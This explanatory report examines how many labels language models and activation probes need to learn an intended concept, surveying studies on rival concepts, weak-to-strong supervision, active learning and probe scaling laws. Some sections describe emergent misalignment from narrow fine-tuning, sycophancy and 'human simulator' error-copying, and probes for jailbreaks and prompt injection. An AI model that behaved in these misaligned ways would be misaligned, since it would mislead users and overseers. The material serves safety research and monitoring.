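Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two other unsupervised methods had separated positive reviews from negative ones before this change, but their accuracy on sentiment then fell to chance. The other two methods instead separated the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

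A more natural rival had the same effect. The researchers inserted a sentence giving the opinion of someone called Alice, again at random, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. (They may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.)

In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She was always right except about companies, which she misclassified because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer and the rest gave the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so which concept each one learned depended on chance. The other two methods mostly gave the right answer.

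Ordinary linear probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments. That makes sense because "Banana" and "Shed" were unrelated to sentiment, so about half of any random set of labelled reviews would rule them out as the concept being labelled. The labels would have been far less useful if the added word had matched the sentiment of nearly every review.

### Rivals in arithmetic, politics and online comments

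Canavan and colleagues extended these tests to newer methods, including the simple prompting technique from Shrivastava and colleagues, which uses a model's own predictions as the examples in its next prompt. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains on correct labels for easy cases in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. Their easy cases were statements about which of two numbers is larger.

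The main test used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had to identify the correct one. The researchers then added a cue to one of the two solutions, chosen at random:

| Cue | How the researchers added it | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user reports that a professor gave this solution's answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
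| Punctuation | Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution is in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three cues to the model. They did not measure salience separately, so this explanation of the ranking is plausible but untested.

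The effect was stronger with naturally occurring features. LIAR is a collection of statements by politicians and other public figures, with uncorrelated labels for whether each statement is factually correct and whether it leans left or right. Every method tracked political leaning when the prompt was about political leaning, and every method except one type of ensemble still tracked it more closely than factual correctness when the prompt was about factual correctness.

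So naming the concept in the prompt was not enough here, though it was on the benchmarks in the previous section. Some of the gap may be due to ability instead of salience. The wording of a statement often reveals its politics, but checking whether it is true takes knowledge that an 8-billion-parameter model may not have.

Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, avoids that problem because both concepts are visible in the text. The prompt asked either whether a comment was toxic or whether it was sexually explicit. Even when it asked about explicitness, every method except the one that reuses the model's own predictions tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

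Easy labelled cases did not solve the problem. The probe trained only on correctly labelled number comparisons, with no political statements, also tracked political leaning on LIAR and toxicity on Civil Comments. Adding the easy labels to CCS did not prevent this either. The two-concept model from earlier suggests a reason. If political statements differ greatly along one direction in the activations, a probe that points even slightly along that direction will mostly measure political leaning. Labels on number comparisons do not correct this, because number comparisons do not vary in political leaning.

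The ensembles that succeeded on LIAR combined the 128 or 256 directions along which the activations varied most. They weighted each direction either by whether it agreed with the rest or by how well it sorted the easy examples. This lets weaker concepts influence the result, whereas using only the strongest direction excludes them. But the same ensembles failed on Civil Comments. Grouping the activations first, a technique designed to remove prominent distractions, had little effect on the sycophancy cue.

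In two further tests, rival concepts appeared without anyone adding a cue. In one, the task was to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, and at least 99% of the training sequences were safe. With so few malicious examples, a method that looks for the main differences in its training data will usually find a difference other than the one between safe and malicious. No method that used this training data scored an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not use it, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model.

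Even these scores may be too high. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a probe could do better than chance just by recognising that model's style. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' own summary of the work, also mentions answer length as a distraction in this dataset.

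The other test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores only to the mathematics. Several methods ranked the mathematical answers well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none was much more confident about them than about the opinions. The technique that reuses a model's predictions classified all the liberal opinions as correct, sorting the opinions consistently by something other than truth.

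### A supervisor's mistakes

When the labels come from a fallible supervisor, the intended concept always has a rival, "what the supervisor would answer". The rival fits every label, while the intended concept fits only the ones the supervisor got right. More labels from the same supervisor add evidence for the rival, and with unlimited labels a student trained to match them would learn to copy the supervisor exactly. That may be why extra poor labels eventually stopped helping in Mallen and Belrose's experiments with labelling budgets.

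In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, researchers at OpenAI measured how far students avoid this. They fine-tuned strong models on the labels of weaker ones and computed the share of the performance gap that each student recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

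On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. On chess puzzles, results were mixed, and larger students recovered a smaller share.

Larger students were less likely to copy the supervisor's errors, even though training rewarded them for doing so and they had more capacity to learn the errors. This would be expected if the intended concept was more salient to them than the supervisor's pattern of mistakes. But the advantage could fade during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy on the chatbot replies often rose at first, then began to fall before the student finished its first pass through the data.

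The researchers got better results on the language tasks by also rewarding the student for being confident in its predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. But this only helps if the student's first guess is closer to the intended concept than the labels are. Where a rival concept is more salient, as on LIAR, rewarding confidence could just as easily reinforce the rival.

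Human supervisors may be a harder case than weak models. Every language model gets a lot of practice predicting what people write, including their mistakes, whereas GPT-4's pretraining did not specifically teach it to predict the mistakes of smaller models. "What a person would say" could therefore be a highly salient concept. Researchers call a model that learns this concept a human simulator.

### Choosing examples that separate the concepts

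The direct remedy is to label examples that fit one concept but not the other. Someone who knows the rival concept can look for such examples or write them. Often nobody knows it, and Tamkin and colleagues tested whether a pretrained model can find the examples by itself.

They used active learning, in which the model helps to choose what people label next. They fine-tuned a model on a small labelled set, had it classify a large unlabelled pool, and obtained labels for the examples on which it was least confident. They then retrained the model with the new labels and repeated the process. Compared with labelling examples at random, this improved accuracy on all four of their main datasets:

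| Task | Gain in accuracy (points) | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | 11 | 5 times fewer |
| Species in wildlife-camera photographs | 9 | 1.8 times fewer |
| Whether a photograph contains a person | 2 | 1.6 times fewer |
| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | 1 | 1.3 times fewer |

In the bird photographs described earlier, the models picked mismatched photographs, which show water birds on land or land birds on water, far more often than random choice would. Accuracy on these photographs rose by 25 points. When Tamkin and colleagues made mismatched photographs more common, the benefit shrank because random choice then included enough of them.

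Active learning needed a pretrained network to help, and without pretraining it was no better than random choice and sometimes worse. The researchers think this is because pretrained activations separate both the birds and the backgrounds more clearly, though the difference they measured was modest. A linear classifier identified the right combination of bird and background for 40% of photographs with a pretrained network and 31% with an untrained one. Guessing gives 25%. Active learning also did not help with tumour images and satellite photographs, which look very different from the pictures used in pretraining.

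The two-concept model shows why low confidence is a useful signal, but less so when the rival concept is strong. If the labels fit both concepts, the mean-difference probe's score has size *a*² + *b*² on inputs where the concepts agree and *a*² − *b*² where they disagree. When the concepts are equally strong, the score on the disagreeing inputs is zero, so the probe is unsure about them. When the rival is four times as strong, the two scores are 17 and 15 in units of *b*², and noise can easily hide the difference.

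Suppose the concepts disagree on 5% of the pool and the noise is unchanged (σ = *b*/2). If the concepts are equally strong, disambiguating examples make up about three quarters of the 1% of inputs with the least certain scores. That share falls to a third if the rival is four times as strong, and to an eighth if it is ten times as strong. This is still better than choosing at random, but the method becomes less efficient as the rival gets stronger, which is when disambiguating examples are most needed.

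Existing labels can also help to reveal a rival concept. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a screening test for cues that a text classifier may be using. If the suspected cue for "positive" is length, the test measures how often the classifier calls long reviews positive when their label is "negative". A rate significantly higher than among short reviews suggests that the classifier relies on length. The test can't be used if length and tone coincide in all the labelled data, because there are then no long negative reviews to check.

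Active learning has a similar limit, since a model can only select examples that are in the pool. Tamkin and colleagues add that a person must label the selected examples, and that the labels must be mostly correct.

Correct answers are hardest to get when the rival concept is the labeller's own judgement. The examples that separate "true" from "what the labeller believes" are the ones the labeller gets wrong, and the labeller will give them the label that fits the rival. An expert can correct a novice's labels, but when nobody can yet answer a question reliably, no one can supply the correct label. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail on such questions without anyone noticing, because detecting the failure would require those same missing labels.

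## Targets the representation does not favour

Most of the concepts discussed so far, such as truth, toxicity and sentiment, appear throughout the text that language models learn from. People may also want a model to learn a distinction that is rare, private or oddly shaped. A target can be unusual in at least four ways, and the labels have to supply different information in each case.

| Unusual target | Example | What the labels must supply |
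|---|---|---|
| Represented but rarely relevant | Whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | Which familiar concept the labeller means |
| Idiosyncratic | Poems are "better" if they mention the sun | A private meaning for a familiar word |
| Patchwork | Whether a reply follows the user's instruction | Examples of each kind of case |
| Absent | Whether a string belongs to a randomly generated language | The rule itself |

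A real target can combine an unusual definition with unrelated cases. For example, a hospital might define "urgent" messages in its own way and include a dozen unrelated situations.

### Familiar concepts that seldom matter

Predicting text well takes some sense of who wrote it, but few tasks are about the author's gender. Wen and colleagues' experiment with blog posts, described earlier, shows that such a concept can be brought out without labels, since Llama did nearly as well without them as with correct ones. Annotators labelled 48 pairs of posts for use as examples in the prompt, but only 53.8% of their labels were correct, and Llama did much worse with those examples than with the unsupervised method.

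Most of the information about the target here came from naming the concept in the prompt. Without the name, the labels would have to single out gender from everything else that differs between two posts. If a model represented a million such concepts and favoured none of them, 20 well-chosen labels would be enough, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. More labels are needed when the model strongly favours another concept. GPT-3 can presumably tell long texts from short ones, but Si and colleagues could not get it to label texts by length reliably, even with disambiguating examples.

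### Private meanings

Wen and colleagues designed their poem task to be impossible without labels. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, kept pairs in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. They asked Llama 70B only which poem was better. Internal Coherence Maximization could do no better than chance, because nothing in the prompt or the poems indicated that mentioning the sun made a poem better.

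Despite this failure, a few labels might be enough to specify the target. "Mentions the sun" is an easy concept that one sentence of instruction could explain. A rival rule might be that the better poem contains some other word and the worse one does not. If that word has nothing to do with the sun, the rule fits a random pair at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that it fits ten pairs in a row is at most about one in a million. Even with 10,000 such rules, the chance that any of them fits all ten pairs is below 1%. Rules based on words like "dawn" and "golden" would take more labels to rule out because these words often appear in the same poems as "sun". A real learner may also use its labels less efficiently than assumed here.

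Research on personalised chatbots gives some idea of how many labels more realistic preferences need. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a model that predicts which of two replies a particular user will prefer. Its accuracy on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, was 59.8% with one earlier choice per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Three choices, each between two replies, carry at most three bits, enough to tell apart eight types of user, so most of the information the model used must have come from elsewhere, such as tastes that many users share.

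*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated users who answered a fixed questionnaire. For eight of these users, GPT-4o chose among four answers to questions such as "What is civil engineering?" It based its choices on user profiles that combined preferences for simple or expert, brief or detailed, and humorous or impersonal answers. Another ten users were characters in a fantasy game, who chose among three actions.

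GPT-4o read each questionnaire without seeing anyone's choices and listed 20 features on which the options differed, such as humour. A small language model then scored every option on every feature. All that remained to learn for each user was a list of 20 weights, λ. If φ(*r*) is the list of feature scores for option *r*, the predicted chance that the user picks it is

*p*(*r*) = *e*^(λ · φ(*r*)) / Σₖ *e*^(λ · φ(*r*ₖ)),

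where the sum runs over all the options. The table compares this approach with two others, all using the small model Phi-4-Mini and 50 or 64 choices per user.

| Accuracy on new questions (%) | Game characters | Users asking questions |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Earlier choices as examples in the prompt | 45.5 | 30.0 |
| Fine-tuned reward model | 63.9 | 72.0 |
| Weights on 20 features | 69.4 | 75.3 |

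For the users asking questions, the feature weights worked about as well with only 16 choices. Thonet and colleagues think the prompts did badly because the model had to answer with an option's number, which is an unnatural task for it.

These users were easy to learn, though. Identifying one of eight profiles takes only three bits, and each choice among four options can provide up to two. The tastes were also mixtures of ordinary features. Grog, an aggressive half-orc barbarian, was harder to please. The options GPT-4o picked for him scored 2.87 out of 5 for how well they suited him, against an average of 3.46 across all characters. After the model was trained on his choices, its own suggestions scored 3.30, still below its average of 3.55. A questionnaire reveals less about an unusual user when its options mostly suit ordinary ones.

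In *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), a random rule linked each simulated user's writing style to the kind of reply that user liked. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive replies in one run and the opposite in the next. With ten styles and ten qualities of reply, specifying the whole rule takes about 32 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10! × 2¹⁰).

The best method trained a classifier on feedback from 4,000 users to predict a new user's strongest preference from their earlier prompts, then put that preference into an instruction. With the larger of two models, the personalised reply beat an ordinary one 1.79 times as often as it lost. When the researchers supplied the correct preference directly, the ratio was 2.88, higher than for any method that had to infer it. They did not look for the smallest number of users that would work, and the methods had no list of the ten writing styles,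 so 4,000 is not an estimate of the minimum needed.

Unlabelled data may let a few labels specify more. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns replies that nobody has rated into extra training signals for each user, and finds that these signals can help when a user has given few labels.

### A patchwork of cases

People can use one word for cases that a model does not group together. Checkervarty's study of activation probes, whose 118 attempted predictors came up earlier, shows what this can cost. Each of its three concepts covers several kinds of conversation:

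- **High-stakes situations** come from chatbot conversations, clinical records, talks between doctors and patients, and requests to an AI agent that operates tools.
- **Harmful replies** include bad decisions by an AI in an institutional role, help with damaging everyday requests, answers to dangerous requests, and bad advice on personal dilemmas.
- **Replies that follow the user's instruction** contrast with six kinds of failure. The assistant may refuse a harmless request, give a stereotyped answer, contradict a source, or exaggerate. It may also answer an earlier question instead of the latest one, either in ordinary chat or when the user has supplied documents.

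Four language models wrote labelled conversations for training. Checkervarty trained linear probes on between 10 and 590 of them at a time, mainly using the activations of Gemma 3 27B, and fitted a curve to the AUROC on each of the 14 test sets:

*A*(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + (*n*/*m*)^(−*k*)).

*L* is the starting level, *U* is the level the probe approaches with more data, *m* is the half-gain size, at which the curve is halfway between *L* and *U*, and *k* is the steepness.

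The median half-gain size was 22 conversations for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for following instructions. When the training conversations covered all the kinds of conversation in the test sets, cutting their number from 590 to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.024 for the high-stakes probes and by 0.08 to 0.21 for the instruction probes. The concept and test set together explained 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale). The language model that wrote the conversations, the model being probed and the amount of detail in the writing prompt together explained less than 10%.

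Failure to follow instructions might just be hard to detect. To test this, Checkervarty trained three probes for each kind of conversation: one on that kind alone, one on the full mixture, and one on the mixture without that kind. The table gives medians, first for AI-written training conversations and then for conversations from the same sources as the test sets.

| AI-written / same source as test | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
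|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, one kind alone | 7 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 17 |
| Half-gain size, full mixture | 8 / 16 | 18 / 20 | 117 / 75 |
| Share of improvement kept without that kind (%) | 95 / 95 | 90 / 76 | 67 / 51 |
| AUROC on other kinds after training on one | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

When trained only on AI-written examples, probes for following instructions needed 11 examples, against 7 for the other concepts, which suggests that the concept is not difficult throughout. With the full mixture, the gap grew to a factor of about ten. On a logarithmic scale, training on AI-written examples alone removes 79% of that gap, and Checkervarty attributes this part to coverage. Training only on conversations from the same sources as the test sets removes 66%.

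The gap depends mainly on whether a probe trained on one kind of case also recognises the others. The number of kinds does not explain it, since six kinds against four would account for a factor of only 1.5. A probe trained on clinical records also recognises high-stakes chatbot conversations. But a probe trained on needless refusals scored an AUROC of just 0.56 on the other five kinds of instruction failure, even though its training examples came from the same source as the test set.

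These results show that the parts of "follows the instruction" are easy to learn separately, which counts against the idea that it is a single faint signal that takes many labels to find. Salience can still help explain why learning one part does so little for the others. Among needless refusals, the labels fit "follows the instruction" and "does not refuse" equally well, and a probe that learns "does not refuse" will not detect exaggeration. An exaggerated reply is a disambiguating example for those two concepts. The extra labels may be needed to rule out a different rival concept in each kind of case. Checkervarty did not test which rivals the probes had learned, so this is an interpretation.

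The grouping is not obvious from the activations. For all three concepts, the directions that separate positive from negative examples were nearly perpendicular from one kind of case to the next. Yet a direction found on one kind of high-stakes conversation sorted the other kinds with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for instruction failures. The angles alone would not have revealed the difference in how many labels the concepts need.

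The evidence covers only three concepts, and the estimates for individual test sets are rough. Leaving out one test set moves the 66% figure to between 53% and 77%, depending on which one. One exception is a set of harmful replies for which AI-written training examples of the matching kind worked less well than the rest of the mixture.

### A target narrower than the model's own grouping

The opposite mismatch occurs when someone wants only part of what a model treats as one group. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the effect was published found it highly unexpected. People do not usually group bad medical advice with praise for dictators, so they would not think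 to label examples that separate the two.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, tried to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. After they fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions, but also misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. "Bad advice about medicine" and "bad advice about anything" both fit the training examples, and the model learned something much closer to the broader rule.

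Adding good advice on other subjects did not work well, even though it should distinguish giving bad medical advice from being misaligned in general. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. With twelve good examples for every bad one, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

The researchers succeeded by penalising any change in the model's predictions on other subjects. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The penalty provides far more information than a label does, because the original model supplies a full set of probabilities at every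 token.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways:

1. For **efficiency**, they scaled the learned changes to the weights up and down and measured the training loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss with smaller changes.
2. For **stability**, they replaced the learned weights *x* with √(1 − ε²) *x* + ε*y*, where *y* is random noise perpendicular to *x*. As ε grew, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution.
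3. For **reversion**, they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training. It became generally misaligned.

The efficiency result fits the earlier account of small weights as an inductive bias. The general solution also fitted the medical examples better, which is more surprising. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model must first recognise a question as medical, and that rare mistakes greatly increase its loss. For example, if the general model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.5, its loss is one bit. A narrow model that gives the answer a probability of 0.55 on 95% of questions and 0.01 on the rest gives it a higher probability on average, but its average loss is 1.15 bits. A reader objected that a model can surely recognise medical questions, and could treat doubtful ones as medical. The team had not yet tested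 the researcher's explanation.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that models have one general category of misbehaviour. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was to the data, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

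They also compared the activation directions that separate misaligned from ordinary answers. In one model, the directions from fine-tuning on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular (−0.04). Which group a model extends its training to therefore seems to depend on the training data, including its format.

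The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. For three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data, so part of the effect may come from the kind of question rather than from distance. Still, if distance matters this much, examples from nearby subjects should confine a behaviour better than examples from distant ones, though nobody tested this directly in these experiments.

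### Rules the model does not have

When a model lacks a concept, it has to learn the concept from the labels, because they can't elicit what isn't there. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tested this with simple, randomly generated languages. Each language is defined by a machine with three internal states that reads the letters a, b and c. Each letter moves the machine to a state, which outputs 0 or 1.

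One such machine counts a as 0, b as 1 and c as 2, and outputs 1 whenever the total so far is divisible by three. For the string "abca", its outputs are 1, 0, 1 and 1. In the main test, Gupta and colleagues gave language models 30 letters with the outputs for the first 29, and had them predict the last output. They compared the models with simple programs that received the same examples.

| Learner | Accuracy (%) |
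|---|---|
| Always giving the machine's more common output | 68.9 |
| GPT-5, examples only | 83.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, examples only (the best language model) | 88.7 |
| Copying what followed the last few characters earlier | 93.5 |
| Checking every possible three-state machine | 96.4 |
| GPT-5, told that the rule is a three-state machine | 96.7 |

There are 78,786 of these machines, so about 16 bits are enough to identify one. A program designed to consider only these machines can usually work out the answer from 29 outputs. The copying program has no built-in information about the machines, but its inductive bias suits them because recent letters and outputs often determine the next output. The language models were trained on vastly more text but did worse with the same examples.

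GPT-5 reached its last score with a description and no additional examples. Its accuracy stayed at 83.6% when it was asked to reason step by step without the description, so the gain came from the description, which narrowed the possible rules to a set that GPT-5 could search. GPT-4o, which was not built to reason at length, did not benefit from the description. On another task, completing strings so that they belonged to a language, a story about rooms and portals that explained the structure raised GPT-5's score from 77.9% to 87.5%, but the more technical description lowered it.

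Novelty may not fully explain this. The divisible-by-three machine is better known than most, yet the two language models that Gupta and colleagues examined closely did worse on it than on the average machine. The newest model in the experiment came out in August 2025, and the researchers tested it on only 30 machines. They also kept the number of examples fixed, so the results show that the models used examples inefficiently, but not how many more examples the models would have needed. Transformers, the type of network behind these language models, can learn such rules from examples. Gupta and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers trained on this kind of language outperformed simple copying programs.

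### Lowering the cost

Asking a model about a concept before reading its activations can reduce the number of labels needed to specify that concept. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, gave a version of GPT-4o a passage followed by a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" They then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the last token, just before the model would answer. They tested this on violence, harassment, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews.

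The question generally improved the probe and helped most when there were few labels. Tillman and Mossing suggest that it makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token. In the two-concept model from earlier, this would increase *b*, the strength of the intended concept. If *b* doubled and everything else stayed the same, a mean-difference probe would need one-sixteenth as many labels. The experiment did not measure *b*, so the calculation only illustrates why a modest change in the activations could greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

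GPT-4o's own answer to the question was a strong baseline that needed no labels. Probes could outperform it with enough training data, most clearly at spotting wrong answers. Adding between 1 and 32 labelled examples to the prompt did not improve the model's answers, and for violence and harassment it tended to make them worse. This may be partly because the passages were often long. All four concepts also have familiar names, so a question can identify them directly, whereas asking whether a poem is "better" would not direct the model's attention to the sun.

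For a patchwork, the most useful step is to list the kinds of case and collect examples of each. Checkervarty gives a rule for how much data this takes. If a concept has *K* kinds, and a probe trained on one kind has an AUROC of *T* on the others, the full mixture should need about

1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

times as many examples as one kind alone. When *T* = 1, every kind covers the others and the multiplier is 1. When *T* = 0.5, no kind helps with another and the multiplier is *K*. For following instructions, with *K* = 6 and *T* = 0.59, it is 5.1. One kind alone had a half-gain size of 17, so the rule predicts about 87 for the mixture, and the measured median was 75. For individual test sets, the predicted multiplier was within a factor of two in 12 of 14 cases with conversations from the same sources, and in 8 of 13 with AI-written ones.

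Adding more examples does not make up for poor ones. Probes trained on AI-written examples of one kind of instruction failure levelled off at a median AUROC of 0.84 when tested on that kind, while probes trained on examples from the same source as the test set reached 0.99 or more.

A plain description can replace many human labels, because a language model can write labelled examples from it. Checkervarty wrote a short description for each test set, with one sentence for the situation and one for each label. When the training conversations were generated from these descriptions, the median half-gain size for instruction failures fell to 38, from about 100 with a longer prompt covering all six kinds. GPT-5's results on random languages also improved, as did the personalised chatbots in *APM*, when researchers stated in words what the models had struggled to infer.

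Canavan and colleagues' tests on political statements showed that naming a concept is not always enough to specify it. A description can also omit something important. On four of Checkervarty's test sets, probes trained from the short descriptions scored between 0.08 and 0.23 lower than those trained from the longer prompt, because the labels depended on a detail missing from the short version. The person writing a description may not notice such an omission until they see a few labelled examples of the real cases.

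## How model size changes the number of labels needed

Another way to reduce the number of labels is to use a larger model. *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020) gave early evidence for this by training networks of different sizes on unlabelled photographs and then fine-tuning them on small labelled sets. A network ten times as large needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the same accuracy. With 1% of the labels, the accuracy of large and small networks differed by as much as 17 points, compared with 4 points in ordinary supervised training.

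For language models, *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024) proposed that the loss after fine-tuning follows

loss = *A* / (*N*^α *D*^β) + *E*,

where *N* is the size of the model, *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Under this law, a model *k* times as large is worth *k*^(α/β) times as many examples. But the constants vary a lot from task to task, so the exchange rate has to be measured again for each one.

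Fine-tuning can build new features, so these results don't show whether larger models already represent a concept in a way that a few labels can specify. Probes are a better test of this, and Wu and Wei's study of them is the most thorough.

### Twenty models and a million labels

Wu and Wei probed 20 pretrained models from five families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and OLMo 3), with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. They used ten training-set sizes from 32 labels to a million, and repeated each measurement three times. They built six datasets of minimal pairs:

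- **Truth:** a true factual statement and the same statement with a wrong answer swapped in.
- **Sycophancy:** a user makes a true or a false claim, and the assistant agrees in exactly the same words.
- **Policy violation:** the same piece of content appears with a policy clause that it breaks or with one that it does not.
- **General harm:** a harmful request and a harmless one that shares most of its words.
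- **Jailbreak:** such a pair of requests inside the same text designed to make a model comply, or in the same simple code.
- **Prompt injection:** such a pair inside data that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

They trained two kinds of probe on each. The last-token probe described earlier reads a single layer at a single token. The other, CC++, reads every layer at every token and uses its highest smoothed score as the score for the whole text. On the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, CC++ has 100,352 weights, 28 times as many as the last-token probe.

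### The two laws

The first law concerns the error that remains when labels are plentiful. Error here means 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5. With a million labels for truth, the CC++ probe's error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest, roughly following

*E*(*N*) = *A* *N*^(−α),

with *N* in billions of weights, *A* = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Doubling the model's size lowers this floor by about 14%. A probe can't read a fact that the model never learned, which is probably one reason why small models have a high floor on truth.

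The second law describes how the error approaches the floor as the number of labels *D* grows:

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × *H* / (*H* + *D*), where *H* = *B*/√*N*.

*H*, the half-gain size, is the number of labels at which the probe is halfway from guessing to its floor. The constant *B* is 3,400 labels for truth on Qwen2.5. (The "B" in "72B" stands for billion weights.) Under this law, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to get halfway to its own floor, and its floor is lower too.

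The square root is an approximation. Wu and Wei fitted a half-gain size to each Qwen2.5 model separately and got 8,200 labels for the 0.5B model and 240 for the 72B model. The decline in between was uneven, with 980 at 3B, 2,100 at 7B, 850 at 14B and 1,400 at 32B. The best-fitting power of *N* was −0.51, with a standard error of 0.15.

The larger models need fewer labels even though their probes have more weights to fit. The last-token probe has 896 weights on the smallest model and 8,192 on the largest, but its half-gain size fell from about 1,800 labels to about 15. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the smallest training set had 32 labels. In the two-concept model from earlier, the number of labels needed to overcome noise is proportional to the number of dimensions and inversely proportional to the fourth power of the concept's strength relative to the noise. If that formula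 applied here, a roughly sixfold increase in relative strength would be enough to explain the whole drop.

### A worked example

To find the number of labels needed for a target error *T*, rearrange the second law:

*D* = *H* × (0.5 − *T*) / (*T* − *E*(*N*)).

For a 7B model and a target of 0.2, the floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22), or about 0.098, and the half-gain size is 3,400/√7, or about 1,285. So *D* is 1,285 × 0.3/0.102, or about 3,800 labels. The table gives the same calculation for three model sizes, alongside the number of labels needed according to Wu and Wei's measured curves.

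| Qwen2.5 model, truth | Floor from the law | Half-gain size from the law | Labels for an error of 0.2, from the law | Labels for an error of 0.2, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.175 | 4,800 | 57,000 | 310,000 |
| 7B | 0.098 | 1,300 | 3,800 | 6,200 |
| 72B | 0.059 | 400 | 850 | 480 |

According to the law, the largest model needs about 67 times fewer labels than the smallest. The smaller half-gain size accounts for a factor of 12, and the lower floor accounts for the remaining factor of 5.6. The measured difference was nearly 650-fold.

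The law is least accurate for the smallest model because the target is close to that model's floor, where a small error in the fit greatly changes the predicted number of labels. With the measured error of 0.18 as the floor and the model's own half-gain size of 8,200, the formula gives 123,000 labels instead of 57,000, still well short of 310,000. For a target of 0.15, the law correctly implies that no number of labels would be enough for this model. In 80 of 84 cases across all six tasks and two targets, the floor correctly indicated whether a Qwen2.5 model would reach the target within a million labels.

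### How well the laws fit

On the 70 measurements for truth on Qwen2.5, the second law was typically off by 0.030 and at worst by 0.115. On the other five tasks, it was typically off by between 0.025 and 0.045 and at worst by 0.122. These misses are small compared with the difference in error between guessing and a good probe, but large when the probe's error is itself 0.05.

Wu and Wei also fitted the laws to the smaller models in a family and predicted the next size up. The predicted floor was within 0.02 of the measured one in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. Neighbouring sizes often have similar errors, which makes close predictions easier. The law's prediction was within 25% of the true error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for assuming that the next model would have the same floor as the previous one. Predictions of whole learning curves were within 0.02 only 47% of the time.

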